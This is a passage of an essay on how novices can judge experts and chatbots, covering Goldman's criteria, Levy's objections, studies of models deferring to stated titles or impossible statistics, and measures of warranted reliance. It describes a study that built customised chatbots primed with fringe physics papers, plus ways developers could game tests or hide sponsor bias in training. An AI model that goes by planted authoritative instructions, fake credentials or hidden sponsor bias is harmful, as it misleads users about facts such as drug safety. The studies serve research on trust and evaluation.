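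It helped most to have the scientists ignore one another's opinions for the first 50 rounds. Following the best records then greatly improved their accuracy. Having half of them choose whom to listen to at random helped a little. Huang points out that other simulations have had more encouraging results, including one in which scientists slowly learned whom to consult and saw only the results of those they had consulted.

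The scientists in Huang's simulation differ from novices because they also collect evidence. A single user who picks the chatbot with the best record does not change what any chatbot will answer, so the simulation is a reason for that user to distrust short records, but not to ignore records altogether. Waiting for a longer record is harder with chatbots than with coins, because the chatbot version may no longer be available by then.

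Sources copying one another caused the damage in the simulation, and AI developers can do something similar when they train models on a leading competitor's output. If they all copied a model that had taken an early lead, its mistakes could spread to the others, and their records would grow more alike. Pharmacists who consulted the same model could pick up those mistakes too. Someone who then compared the pharmacist's record with those of chatbots A and B might find little difference, even if all three were wrong about the supplement.

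## Whether non-experts can apply the criteria, or leave that to a chatbot

A person who compares the records of a pharmacist and two chatbots needs to know whether the three have learned from one another, and few people outside the field could find that out. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that all five of Goldman's criteria raise difficulties of this kind. He accepts that the criteria identify reliable experts and that people already use them, but he objects that a novice would need expertise to apply them well in a lasting dispute.

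### Levy's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Goldman wants the criteria to give novices grounds for trusting one expert over another, so that we can say who trusts well and who trusts badly.
2. In a lasting dispute, both sides seem to meet each criterion, and only someone who knows the field can tell which side really does.
3. An expert who decides a question in someone else's field by assessing the evidence alone is usually unreliable. Philosophers call this epistemic trespassing.
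4. A novice who decides such a question knows even less than a trespassing expert, and so is at least as unreliable.
5. Anyone who learns that a judgement came about in this way has a reason to give it up.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that only specialists can tell which side meets a criterion. Levy defends this claim mainly with examples from the disputes over climate change and COVID-19.

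A climate sceptic trained in debate will seem more convincing than a scientist without that training. The scientific consensus is easy to look up, but sceptics dismiss it as groupthink, meaning that the scientists are not independent. But no scientist is fully independent. A biologist accepts evolution partly on trust, and ignores whole lines of research because colleagues have abandoned them. The right amount of deference differs between subfields, so an outsider can't tell when there is too much. Credentials don't resolve the question either, since campaigners against mainstream science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

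Each side also accuses the other of having a financial interest. Industry money looks worse, but many scientists' salaries depend on grants. Defenders of the consensus often reply that anyone who refuted it would become famous. Levy answers that collecting strong evidence against it would take years and the help of many laboratories, and a dissenter would struggle to get that help. He thinks a novice who seriously wonders whether climate scientists are as compromised as industry's experts has no good way to find out, though he doesn't believe they are.

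People could not agree on what counted as success in responding to COVID-19. Lockdowns probably prevented many deaths, but they also slowed the economy and isolated people. Researchers disagree even about how many deaths the 2008 recession caused. Some estimate at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in the OECD countries, but others find that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. If experts cannot agree on how a past forecast turned out, a novice cannot use that forecast to judge the forecaster.

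Levy grants that some track records are easy to read, but thinks that people quickly settle disputes where such records exist: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". Even a good mechanic's record leaves some questions open. If new brake pads work well, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing.

In his view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust their professors, and someone who trusts a sceptical broadcaster will trust its guests. Both consider credentials, but they reach different conclusions because they started with different institutions. Applying the criteria more carefully would not help someone who started by trusting the wrong ones.

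In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) compare Goldman's list with habits that Hugo Mercier identified in a review of research on how people evaluate messages. People already give more weight to sources that have been right before, hold the majority view or have a reason to be diligent. They also check messages against what they already believe, so a false belief can lead them to reject a true answer. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo complain that philosophers have assumed novices are competent and unbiased.

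### Replies from Anderson, Brennan and Guerrero

Anderson holds that citizens can judge experts at second hand, and she too used the climate dispute as her test case. On Wikipedia she found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also looked into a petition against the consensus. Of its 31,072 signers, only 3,697 claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth science. When *Scientific American* sampled 30 who claimed a doctorate in climate science, it found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign. People can follow this evidence without understanding climate science, and it greatly weakens the impression that both sides have comparable experts.

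Levy could answer that Anderson was extending her own trust in Wikipedia, scientific journals and national academies. Someone who thinks that journals shut out dissenters would not find her figures convincing. But a novice who cannot tell whether a consensus is groupthink can still treat it as evidence, though weaker evidence. Suppose that a properly formed consensus would favour a claim 90% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false, while groupthink would favour it either way. A novice who starts with even odds and sees a 30% chance of groupthink should be 72% confident in the claim after learning that the consensus favours it, compared with 90% if groupthink were impossible.

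Anderson's test of whether people respond to criticism is easier for a clever dissenter to pass. Her denier of evolution fails it because he repeats a claim after hearing the fossil evidence against it. She concedes that if he had said the fossils belonged to reptiles, his answer would have had the form of a rational response, and a layperson could not have faulted him on this ground. Laypeople can therefore use the test to identify careless dissenters, but Levy worries mostly about skilled ones.

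She also admits that many people who could judge experts well do not do so. In 2010, 48% of Americans thought that claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated, up from 30% in 2006. One of her explanations is that people judge experts by whether their conclusions suit their own values. Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors:

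| Participants' values | Trusted an author who saw high climate risk | Trusted an author who saw low climate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian and communitarian | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchical and individualist | 23% | 86% |

The participants did not need to know any climatology to see that the credentials were the same. This suggests that at least some misplaced trust comes from applying the criteria unevenly, which people might learn to correct.

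Johnny Brennan's advice addresses this problem. As Levy describes it, novices should examine their own way of judging experts as well as the experts themselves. The person with the supplement, for instance, could ask whether they would still trust chatbot A if it had given the opposite answer. This may expose a bias, but it won't show which chatbot is right, and people with a firm but mistaken opinion may be the least likely to try it. Brennan was only cautiously hopeful, and in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective he agreed that two critics were right to temper his optimism further.

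Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, shares many of Levy's doubts. He is concerned with cases in which an expert's interests differ from the novice's, as they often do with mechanics, doctors and politicians, and he denies that people may simply believe what they hear in such cases. He distinguishes four things a novice may need to know:

- whether someone is an expert at all
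- which of two experts knows more
- whether the expert is being sincere
- whether this particular statement is likely to be true

A degree is some evidence that a person is an expert, but hardly any evidence that they are sincere. Learning that a mechanic profits from repairs doesn't help anyone judge the mechanic, because everyone already knows it.

Guerrero is less pessimistic than Levy about track records. He thinks an expert's testimony can justify a belief if a novice has evidence that the expert has often been right and has behaved honestly. Such records are patchy, hard to find or missing, but somebody could fix this. Another solution is to make experts share the risk. He mentions a story about the officials in charge of preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000, who were on a plane as the new year began. A passenger who knew this would not have needed to judge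 the officials' expertise.

### Whether the objection is weaker for chatbots

Levy's argument is weaker in one respect for chatbots than for people. Outsiders can test two chatbots on thousands of questions with known answers, which nobody could do with two climate scientists. Levy says that people would already have used a track record if it were helpful, but this assumes they have had time to do so. New models come out several times a year, so a helpful record may exist that few users have seen.

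Levy uses ChatGPT as an example of something whose success a novice can judge, because when it breaks down it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. That test is too easy, since a wrong answer about a supplement can be fluent. Testers can catch fluent mistakes by checking answers against a list of correct ones, but they can only make such a list for questions that specialists have settled. Specialists have probably settled many questions about drugs, even if the person asking doesn't know it. On unsettled questions, such as the effects of lockdowns, Levy's objection applies to chatbots as much as to people.

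The argument is stronger in another respect. Levy's novices can at least extend trust from universities and academies they have known all their lives, but no chatbot company has existed for that long. Users may instead trust a chatbot because it writes fluently. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, point out that people expect experts to be fluent, and that most people had never encountered a machine that could write like an expert. Institutions that people already trust can help by testing chatbots. When physicians in Utah check an AI's prescriptions, patients have better grounds for trusting the AI, but only if they trust physicians, as Levy would predict.

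### Asking a chatbot to judge the experts

Goldman ended his paper by asking what kinds of intermediaries could help novices. A chatbot that summarises a dispute is one. The person with the supplement could give chatbot C the answers from A, B and the pharmacist and ask which to believe, leaving C to weigh the rival sources. C can draw on much more pharmacology than the user, so it is not an ordinary novice, but that knowledge may not be enough. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that epistemic trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers think, but only for people with a refined sense of how and to whom they should defer. Several experiments from 2026 give some idea of whether language models have that sense.

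Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on exam questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added a line stating that a person of a certain rank thought a particular option was correct, without giving any reasons. The clearest results came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on one set of medical questions:

| Who endorsed an option | Model's accuracy if the endorsement was right | Model's accuracy if it was wrong |
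|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54% | 54% |
| First-year medical student | 42% | 52% |
| Third-year medical student | 49% | 51% |
| Chief medical resident | 66% | 45% |
| Board-certified physician | 92% | 19% |

A physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more confident. A first-year student's endorsement lowered its accuracy even when the student was right.

Deferring to physicians can be reasonable. If a physician is right with probability *p*, the model's expected accuracy is 0.92*p* + 0.19(1 − *p*). This exceeds the model's accuracy on its own if the physician is right at least about half the time, and it reaches 85% if the physician is right 90% of the time. However, the model's only evidence of expertise was the word "physician", which anyone can type. In a lasting dispute, high-ranking people may also support both sides, so a judge that relies on rank can be led to either answer if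 it hears from only one side.

These results may not apply to the chatbots most people use, because the models were small and Mammen and colleagues took each model's answer from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, without letting it reason first. The pattern also had exceptions. Wrong endorsements made one model, Qwen-2.5-14B, more accurate at algebra, though a professor's helped it less than a high school student's.

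Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared how much language models are swayed by experts and by other language models. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions in each of three areas: reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. Before answering, each model read that one to nine friends, experts or language models had all given the same answer, which was right about half the time. When a wrong answer was attributed to nine experts, the models repeated it on 36.5% of the reading questions, 39% of the reasoning questions and 63.9% of the moral ones. When it was attributed to nine language models, the rates were 16%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Some of these errors would have happened anyway, since the models got 4–12% of the reading and reasoning questions wrong without any advice.

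In a second experiment, language models responded to a disagreement between a person and another model. They seldom changed their answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert's view in 81–95% of cases, depending on the area. If the person was a friend, they moved towards the friend's view in only 28–40% of cases and otherwise towards the other model's. Chatbot C might therefore side with the pharmacist against A mainly because of the pharmacist's title. That would often be sensible, but the user would learn little beyond what they could already infer from the title.

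### Weighing one source against the rest

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models judge the quality of a source's evidence. Six models read workplace chats in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source's estimate differed from the others', and the researchers varied how that source supported it. They measured its influence with a Source Preference Index:

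SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's own estimate, *a* is the dissenting source's estimate and *c* is the average of the other sources' estimates. A score of 0 means the model followed the consensus, and a score of 1 means it followed the dissenter. In one chat, the consensus was about 82% and the dissenter claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52–55%, which gives an SPI of 0.82 to 0.91.

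The dissenter in that chat had reported an impossible statistic, a margin of error covering a range of only 0.06 percentage points, when a sample of 2,400 customers would give a range of about 4 points. Sonnet noticed that the range was suspiciously narrow but still gave the source heavy weight. Across more than a million trials, when a dissenter described a plausible method, adding impossible statistics increased their influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. The models were better at discounting technical jargon that did not fit the subject, and it gave a source hardly any influence.

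The models could detect some of these errors. When given the impossible margin of error on its own and told to review the statistics, all six identified the problem at least 95% of the time. But none identified an impossible statistic in a marketing example more than 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim, so a novice would still have had to work out which criticisms were serious.

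Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist that named the errors to look for. These are the SPI scores when the dissenter stood alone:

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, with checklist | Valid statistics, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
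| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The researchers conclude that such instructions produce only blanket scepticism, because every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. The scores seem more encouraging, because the checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics for all six models, including from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. However, a novice would not know which errors to list. A general instruction to check whether each source's statistics were consistent helped Opus 4.5 nearly as much as the checklist, but made little difference to the other models.

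The person with the supplement could therefore ask chatbot C to examine each answer separately before comparing them. This would not have caught the marketing error, and C might find fault with all three answers. But if C raises a specific objection, such as that a trial had too few patients to support its conclusion, the person can ask the pharmacist about it.

### Fringe science

Judging experts also involves knowing which sources to ignore. Collins and colleagues argue that scientists learn this by spending time with others in their field, which language models cannot do. To show what can go wrong, two physicists on the team chose twenty papers from viXra, an online archive for views outside the mainstream. Ten were about gravitational waves and ten were about the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. The team loaded the papers into two customised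 versions of ChatGPT, with instructions to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work.

The physicists marked the chatbots out of ten on their answers to 11 basic questions. The customised versions scored between 0 and 2, and ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 scored between 6 and 10. One question was whether a deeper law of physics can explain the fine-structure constant. The customised version answered yes, but the physicists say nobody knows yet. The team members who were not physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

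The experiment shows that someone could easily build a misleading chatbot, not that ordinary ones mislead people about physics. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the team needed no access to the model's training. A user who came across such a chatbot would not see the instructions. Ordinary ChatGPT gave mostly correct answers, though it had never spent time among physicists. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of mainstream physics in what people have written about these topics. If so, a chatbot may judge a supplement less reliably when the supplement's sellers have written more about it than anyone else has.

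Ordinary models also did badly on a less familiar problem. The team asked several of them to write up a supposed discovery involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun. Only one or two objected that neutron stars cannot be much heavier than about 2.5 suns, and none noticed that the detector could not have picked up the event. The models might have done better if the team had also asked them whether the discovery was possible.

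### Whether delegation solves the problem

A person who asks chatbot C to choose between A and B must then decide whether to trust C. If C runs on a model similar to A's, its support for A is weak evidence, as is any agreement between similar chatbots. Its support for B is stronger evidence. Suppose all three are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and only A's and C's errors are correlated, at 0.5. When A and B disagree, B is 80% likely to be right if C supports it, but A is only 60% likely to be right if C supports A.

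Checking whether a chatbot judges experts well may be easier than judging the experts oneself, though. One chatbot can judge disputes in many fields, so evidence that it judges well applies to many questions. Researchers can also invent disputes with known answers and change one detail at a time, as Pradhan and Goley did. Nobody could put a human adviser through a million such trials. None of the four research teams tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better judges. Users would still have to trust one group of testers, but they wouldn't have to assess new experts for every question.

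Invented disputes differ somewhat from real ones. To test whether C can recognise the better side of an ongoing scientific controversy, testers would have to wait for the controversy to end, or use one that ended after C's training. Until then, they can usefully check whether C notices planted errors and ignores irrelevant titles, but passing those checks would not show that C would pick the right side.

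Levy would rather improve the information people encounter than their ability to judge it. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and regulation to replace personal reputation. He wants similar arrangements that give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts more visible than charlatans. Chatbot developers could do some of this by choosing which sources their products search and how much weight to give each. That would help even people who never think about who deserves their trust. It would also give developers a great deal of influence over what people believe, and Levy warns that whoever holds such power will be tempted to abuse it.

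## Turning the criteria into measures of warranted reliance

If developers choose which sources people see, outsiders need a way to check whether people rely on chatbots for good reasons. Counting how many people use or trust a chatbot is not enough to show this. Millions might rely on an accurate chatbot only because it writes well, and they would keep relying on it even if the next version were much less accurate.

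### What makes reliance warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call an AI model trustworthy for a given purpose if it can do what the user is counting on it to do, and they call trust in it warranted if that ability causes the trust. In their example, a company with a large budget builds both a good model and an attractive interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface will seldom be disappointed, because good models and attractive interfaces tend to go together. But their trust is unwarranted, even though it is usually well placed, because it would stay the same if the company made the model worse.

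They suggest a test based on this definition. Researchers measure people's trust, change how good the model really is, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and a person can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. The definition of warranted trust can also be applied to reliance, which is warranted if it responds to features that track accuracy and if people would withhold it when those features were absent.

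A novice cannot spot most errors about pharmacology, so they can adjust their reliance to a chatbot's accuracy only by using something they can observe, such as a published test result. Suppose a company weakens chatbot A, and independent testers publish a lower score a month later. A user who goes by the score will rely on A too much for a month and then stop. If nobody repeats the test, the same user will keep relying on A too much. Whether a novice's reliance is warranted therefore depends partly on what other people do.

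A measure might capture how accurate a source is, how well a cue predicts that accuracy, or how much people respond to the cue. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time. Two-thirds of its answers link to a medicines regulator, and 95% of those are right, compared with 80% of the rest. If people follow 85% of the answers in each group, the chatbot is accurate and the link is a valid cue, but people aren't using the link to decide which answers to follow.

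### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly. The cues stand between the truth and the person's judgement, like a lens. As *Whose Alignment?* (2026) explains, researchers usually describe the judgement as a weighted sum of cues:

*J* = β₀ + β₁*C*₁ + β₂*C*₂ + …

*J* might be a person's estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Each *C* is a cue, such as the answer's length or stated confidence, and each β is the weight the person gives that cue. Researchers can then use the same cues to predict which answers are right, and compare the weights people use with the weights that best predict correctness.

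The lens model equation shows what limits a person's success. Leaving out a term for anything the weighted sums miss, it is

achievement = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ.

Achievement is the correlation between the person's judgements and the truth. *R*ₑ is how well the cues can predict the truth, *R*ₛ is how consistently the person applies their own weights, and *G* is how closely their weighted sum matches the best one. If *R*ₑ is 0.5, *R*ₛ is 0.8 and *G* is 0.6, achievement is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. Teaching the person the best weights would raise it to 0.4. Perfect consistency would then raise it to 0.5, and any further improvement would require better cues.

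People seem to learn cues best when told how the task works, which was the most effective form of feedback in the learning studies reviewed in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007). For chatbot users, this might mean telling them that longer answers are no more likely to be right, instead of only telling them which answers they misjudged. Across 259 task environments from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's judgments matched the correct answers fairly well on average. *Whose Alignment?* cites the same research as evidence that people systematically give cues the wrong weights. Both can be true, because a person can do fairly well with imperfect weights when several cues point the same way.

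Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, apply the lens model to AI systems. They argue that people judge a system accurately only if the cues are relevant and available, and people detect and use them. Experiments with chatbots have found problems at each of these points:

- Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising right answers, so length was not a relevant cue.
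- Models' own probabilities were a much better guide, but they are not available to most users.
- People seldom looked at the web addresses behind citations, so they usually could not detect whether the sources were relevant.
- People who saw "Sponsored" labels on books hardly used them when choosing.

Each problem needs a different solution. A company can display a model's probabilities, but no display will make length a good guide to accuracy.

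### Correct switching and correct refusal

Researchers have often measured reliance by how often people's decisions match the AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this also counts people who would have given the same answer without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues avoid the problem by asking people for their own answer first. They then use only cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right:

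Correct switching = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Correct refusal = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was first right and the AI was wrong

The two measures are called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 1 on both.

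Suppose three people each disagree with a chatbot on 50 yes-or-no questions. The chatbot is right on 40 of them, and the person's initial answer is right on the other 10. Ana always follows the chatbot. Ben follows it in 32 of the 40 cases where it is right and keeps his own answer in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. Carla follows it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
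|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 50 | 40 | 40 | 34 |
| Chatbot answers followed | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| Correct switching | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct refusal | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Right advice followed minus wrong advice followed | 0 points | 60 points | 0 points |

Ana and Ben have the same number of right answers, but only Ben can tell when the chatbot is wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists two other common measures: the share of disagreements in which people switch their answer, and their accuracy after disagreeing. Ana and Ben have the same accuracy, and although their switching rates differ, the rates don't show which of them can spot the chatbot's errors.

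The difference matters when the chatbot changes. If a new version is right in only 25 of the 50 disagreements, Ana gets 25 right. Ben still gets 40 right if he recognises errors as well as before, and he follows the chatbot 50% of the time instead of 68%. His reliance passes the test that Jacovi and colleagues suggest because it falls when the chatbot gets worse, while Ana's stays at 100%. But if the new version is right in 45 of the 50, Ana gets 45 right and Ben only 40. Someone who knows that a chatbot is very accurate can have good reason to behave like Ana, so a low refusal rate isn't proof of carelessness.

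Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, correct switching rose from 30% to 39%, while correct refusal hardly changed, going from 72% to 69%.

People without highlighting switched answers almost as often when the advice was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%). Most of them seem simply to have kept their first answer, although the researchers took the high refusal rate as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With highlighting, the gap was a more encouraging 8 points or so, but each rate had a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

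One rate alone can be just as misleading. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples were better at switching to right advice than people shown which features had mattered, but worse at refusing wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points. But people corrected wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, and the explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

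*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used correct switching, and nine used correct refusal. Another ten used an older approach that counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person would have given the same wrong answer alone. Most studies tested novices, and few looked at how reliance develops over time.

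These measures also assume that people have their own answer before they see the advice. Goldman's novice may not have one, and a forced guess would mean little. Researchers could instead test the novice/2-expert problem by showing people two chatbots, A and B, that disagree, and recording how often they choose A when A is right and B when B is right.

### Relying too much or on the wrong answers

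Carla follows the chatbot in 80% of the cases, which is exactly how often it is right, but she often follows it in the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate this kind of mistake from relying too much or too little. They define four scores:

- *R*₀ is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever does better overall.
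- *R* is the best possible score for someone who makes perfect use of the information available.
- *R*ᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- *B* is the person's actual score.

They then calculate two losses:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

In the example, *R*₀ is 80%, because always following the chatbot gives 40 right answers out of 50. Suppose first that the available information is enough to get every answer right, so *R* is 100%. Ben followed the chatbot 34 times. If he had followed it those 34 times only when it was right, he would have had 44 right answers, so his *R*ᵐ is 88%.

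| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total loss | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

All of Carla's loss comes from following the chatbot in the wrong cases, which counting how often she followed it would not reveal. But a low discrimination loss does not show that someone can tell when to follow the chatbot. Ana's is zero because she always follows it and so never chooses when to.

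The results also depend on what people could have known. Suppose the only warning sign is the one Ben uses, which appears with 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 8 of the 40 right ones. When it appears, the chatbot is right half the time, so following it and resisting it work equally well. The best possible score is then 40, and Ana and Ben both reach it. This score is a fairer standard for a novice than one that assumes perfect knowledge, but researchers have to decide which cues the novice could reasonably have used.

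Mistakes can also differ in cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out signals from noise, to score how well people check AI-assisted work. The best rule is to reject an answer if its warning signs are at least β* times as common among wrong answers as among right ones:

β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(value of accepting a right answer + cost of rejecting one) / (value of catching a wrong answer + cost of missing one)]

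If both kinds of mistake matter equally, β* is 4 in the example, because the chatbot is right four times as often as it is wrong. Ben's warning sign is also four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, so using it neither helps nor hurts him. But if missing a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, β* falls to 1.33 and Ben's caution helps him. Counting a rejected right answer as one unit of harm, Ana's mistakes do 30 units of harm and Ben's do 14. Someone worried about a dangerous drug combination therefore has good reason to act like Ben.

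The same paper measures people's ability to discriminate with

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of right answers rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Ben's score is 1.68. Ana rejected nothing, and *z* has no finite value for a share of zero, so the usual correction adds half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total. Her score is then 0.56, although she did not discriminate at all, because there were fewer wrong answers than right ones. The paper advises combining several tasks, since a single one contains few errors. The simple gap between right and wrong advice followed gives Ana the zero she should have.

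### Which cues people go by

Asking people how much they trust a chatbot gives only a rough idea of how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that people who said they would rely more on an AI fact-checker did follow its advice more often, but what people said explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to say they would rely on the system less, while those who used its explanations more said they would rely on it more. Checking the evidence may have made people more careful, or people who were already careful may have been more likely to check it.

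People may also misreport which cues they use. *Whose Alignment?* describes a similar mismatch in organisations, where the weights in official guidelines differ from those practitioners use in their decisions. Users could therefore say in a survey that they value sources highly, even if few of them ever open one.

Usage logs avoid this problem because they record what people do. Ding and colleagues recorded mouse movements, and a chatbot company could record much more, including whether users open a cited page, ask again in a new conversation or challenge an answer. But researchers could not tell from such a log whether users believed the answer, whether the answer was right, or whether users also asked a pharmacist. To measure warranted reliance, researchers would have to combine logs with questions whose answers are known.

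Many of the cues people might use have little to do with accuracy. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, notes that an interface's design can strongly influence how trustworthy a system seems. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) adds endorsements from other users and large numbers of links, and warns that such cues can lead to unwarranted trust, especially on malicious websites.

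The conversation itself may be another such cue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports very large persuasive effects from AI assistants. To find out why people respond differently to helpful and unhelpful assistants, it compares people who talk to an assistant with people who get only a hint. If people only learn how often the assistant's position is right, a hint should influence them as much as a conversation does. Any extra influence from the conversation must come from something else, such as a feeling of personal trust. The comparison therefore separates people's response to a valid cue from their response to how a chatbot delivers it.

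### Indicators for the five criteria

Each of Goldman's criteria suggests something that testers could record about chatbots:

| Criterion | What to record | Who could record it | What it would show | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How much more often readers accept right answers than wrong ones after reading the chatbot's reasons | Researchers, using questions with known answers | Whether the reasons help people recognise errors | Choose test questions on which the chatbot's errors are obvious |
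| Agreement | Correlation between the errors of the sources a person consults | Testers for the errors, and the person's own device for the list of sources | How much a second opinion adds | Sell one model under several names |
| Appraisals | Every test result for the version in use, including bad ones | Independent testers or regulators | Whether a credential applies to this chatbot and this kind of question | Test many versions privately and publish the best result |
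| Interests | Owners, payments and operator instructions, and how answers change when a sponsor pays | Auditors with access to the instructions | The direction and size of any bias | Build the bias into training, where it leaves no instruction to find |
| Past record | Accuracy by topic and version, with the number of answers checked | Testers who keep their questions secret | How often this version is right about this kind of question | Run tests at a higher reasoning setting than users get |

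Error correlation would be most useful to users if expressed as an effective number of independent sources. Someone who asks three chatbots whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 has consulted the equivalent of about 1.5 independent ones. An app could display this number, but it would need a record of which sources the person had consulted, possibly about a medical problem. Calculating the number on the person's device would avoid sending that record to a company.

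Disclosed interests and accuracy by topic should also be fairly easy to publish. Neither would settle the kind of scientific dispute that worries Levy, but both would help with many ordinary questions. For instance, the person with the supplement could see that chatbot A has done well on common drug interactions but that nobody has tested it on supplements.

The indicators in the table describe chatbots and their answers, but most do not show whether these features affect how much people rely on the chatbots. Researchers could test this by varying one cue at a time and measuring whether reliance changes. Lange's four reasons for withholding deference would make good test cases. For example, researchers could tell some participants that a question lies outside the field in which the chatbot has been tested, or that an equally reliable source disagrees. If these participants rely on the answer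 as much as people who were told nothing, they are ignoring a good reason for caution.

A known failure allows a similar test outside the laboratory. Suppose a chatbot's users follow 70% of its answers about both drugs and cooking. News then spreads that it has given dangerous advice about drug interactions, and they follow only 40% of its answers about drugs and 65% of those about cooking. Reliance has fallen by 30 percentage points for drugs and 5 for cooking, so the drop specific to drugs is 25 points. Comparing the two topics helps to separate a response to the failure from a general loss of trust. Reliance should recover if testers confirm that the company has fixed the problem.

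Schlicker and colleagues note that people can underestimate a system after seeing it fail, so a bigger drop isn't always better. If a user at first considers every level of accuracy equally likely, then checks 59 answers and finds them all right, they could reasonably give the next answer a 98% chance of being right. One wrong answer should lower that to only 97%. A failure that reveals a systematic fault, such as a chatbot ignoring kidney disease, justifies a much bigger change, but only on questions where the fault matters.

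### Proposals from Google researchers

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that to deserve trust as a source of knowledge, an AI system should show that it is competent, let others test and disprove its claims, be honest, and be humble about what it doesn't know. The researchers work at Google, which sells such systems.

To show competence, a system would have to pass expert-supervised tests, with agreed thresholds in each field, before wide use. It would also have to distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep its knowledge up to date. To make its claims testable, it would provide a record of its evidence and tools, along with the conditions that would invalidate its conclusion. Those conditions would be especially useful to a novice. If chatbot A's answer includes the assumptions of a low dose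 and healthy kidneys, the person with the supplement can check both without knowing any pharmacology.

Other proposals would make sources easier to identify. Each AI agent would carry a digital credential listing its developer, version and main training data. Agents would log what they ask one another, and a public log would record important model updates. A user could then match a track record to the right version, or discover that chatbots A and B run on the same model. But a genuine credential would not show that an answer is right.

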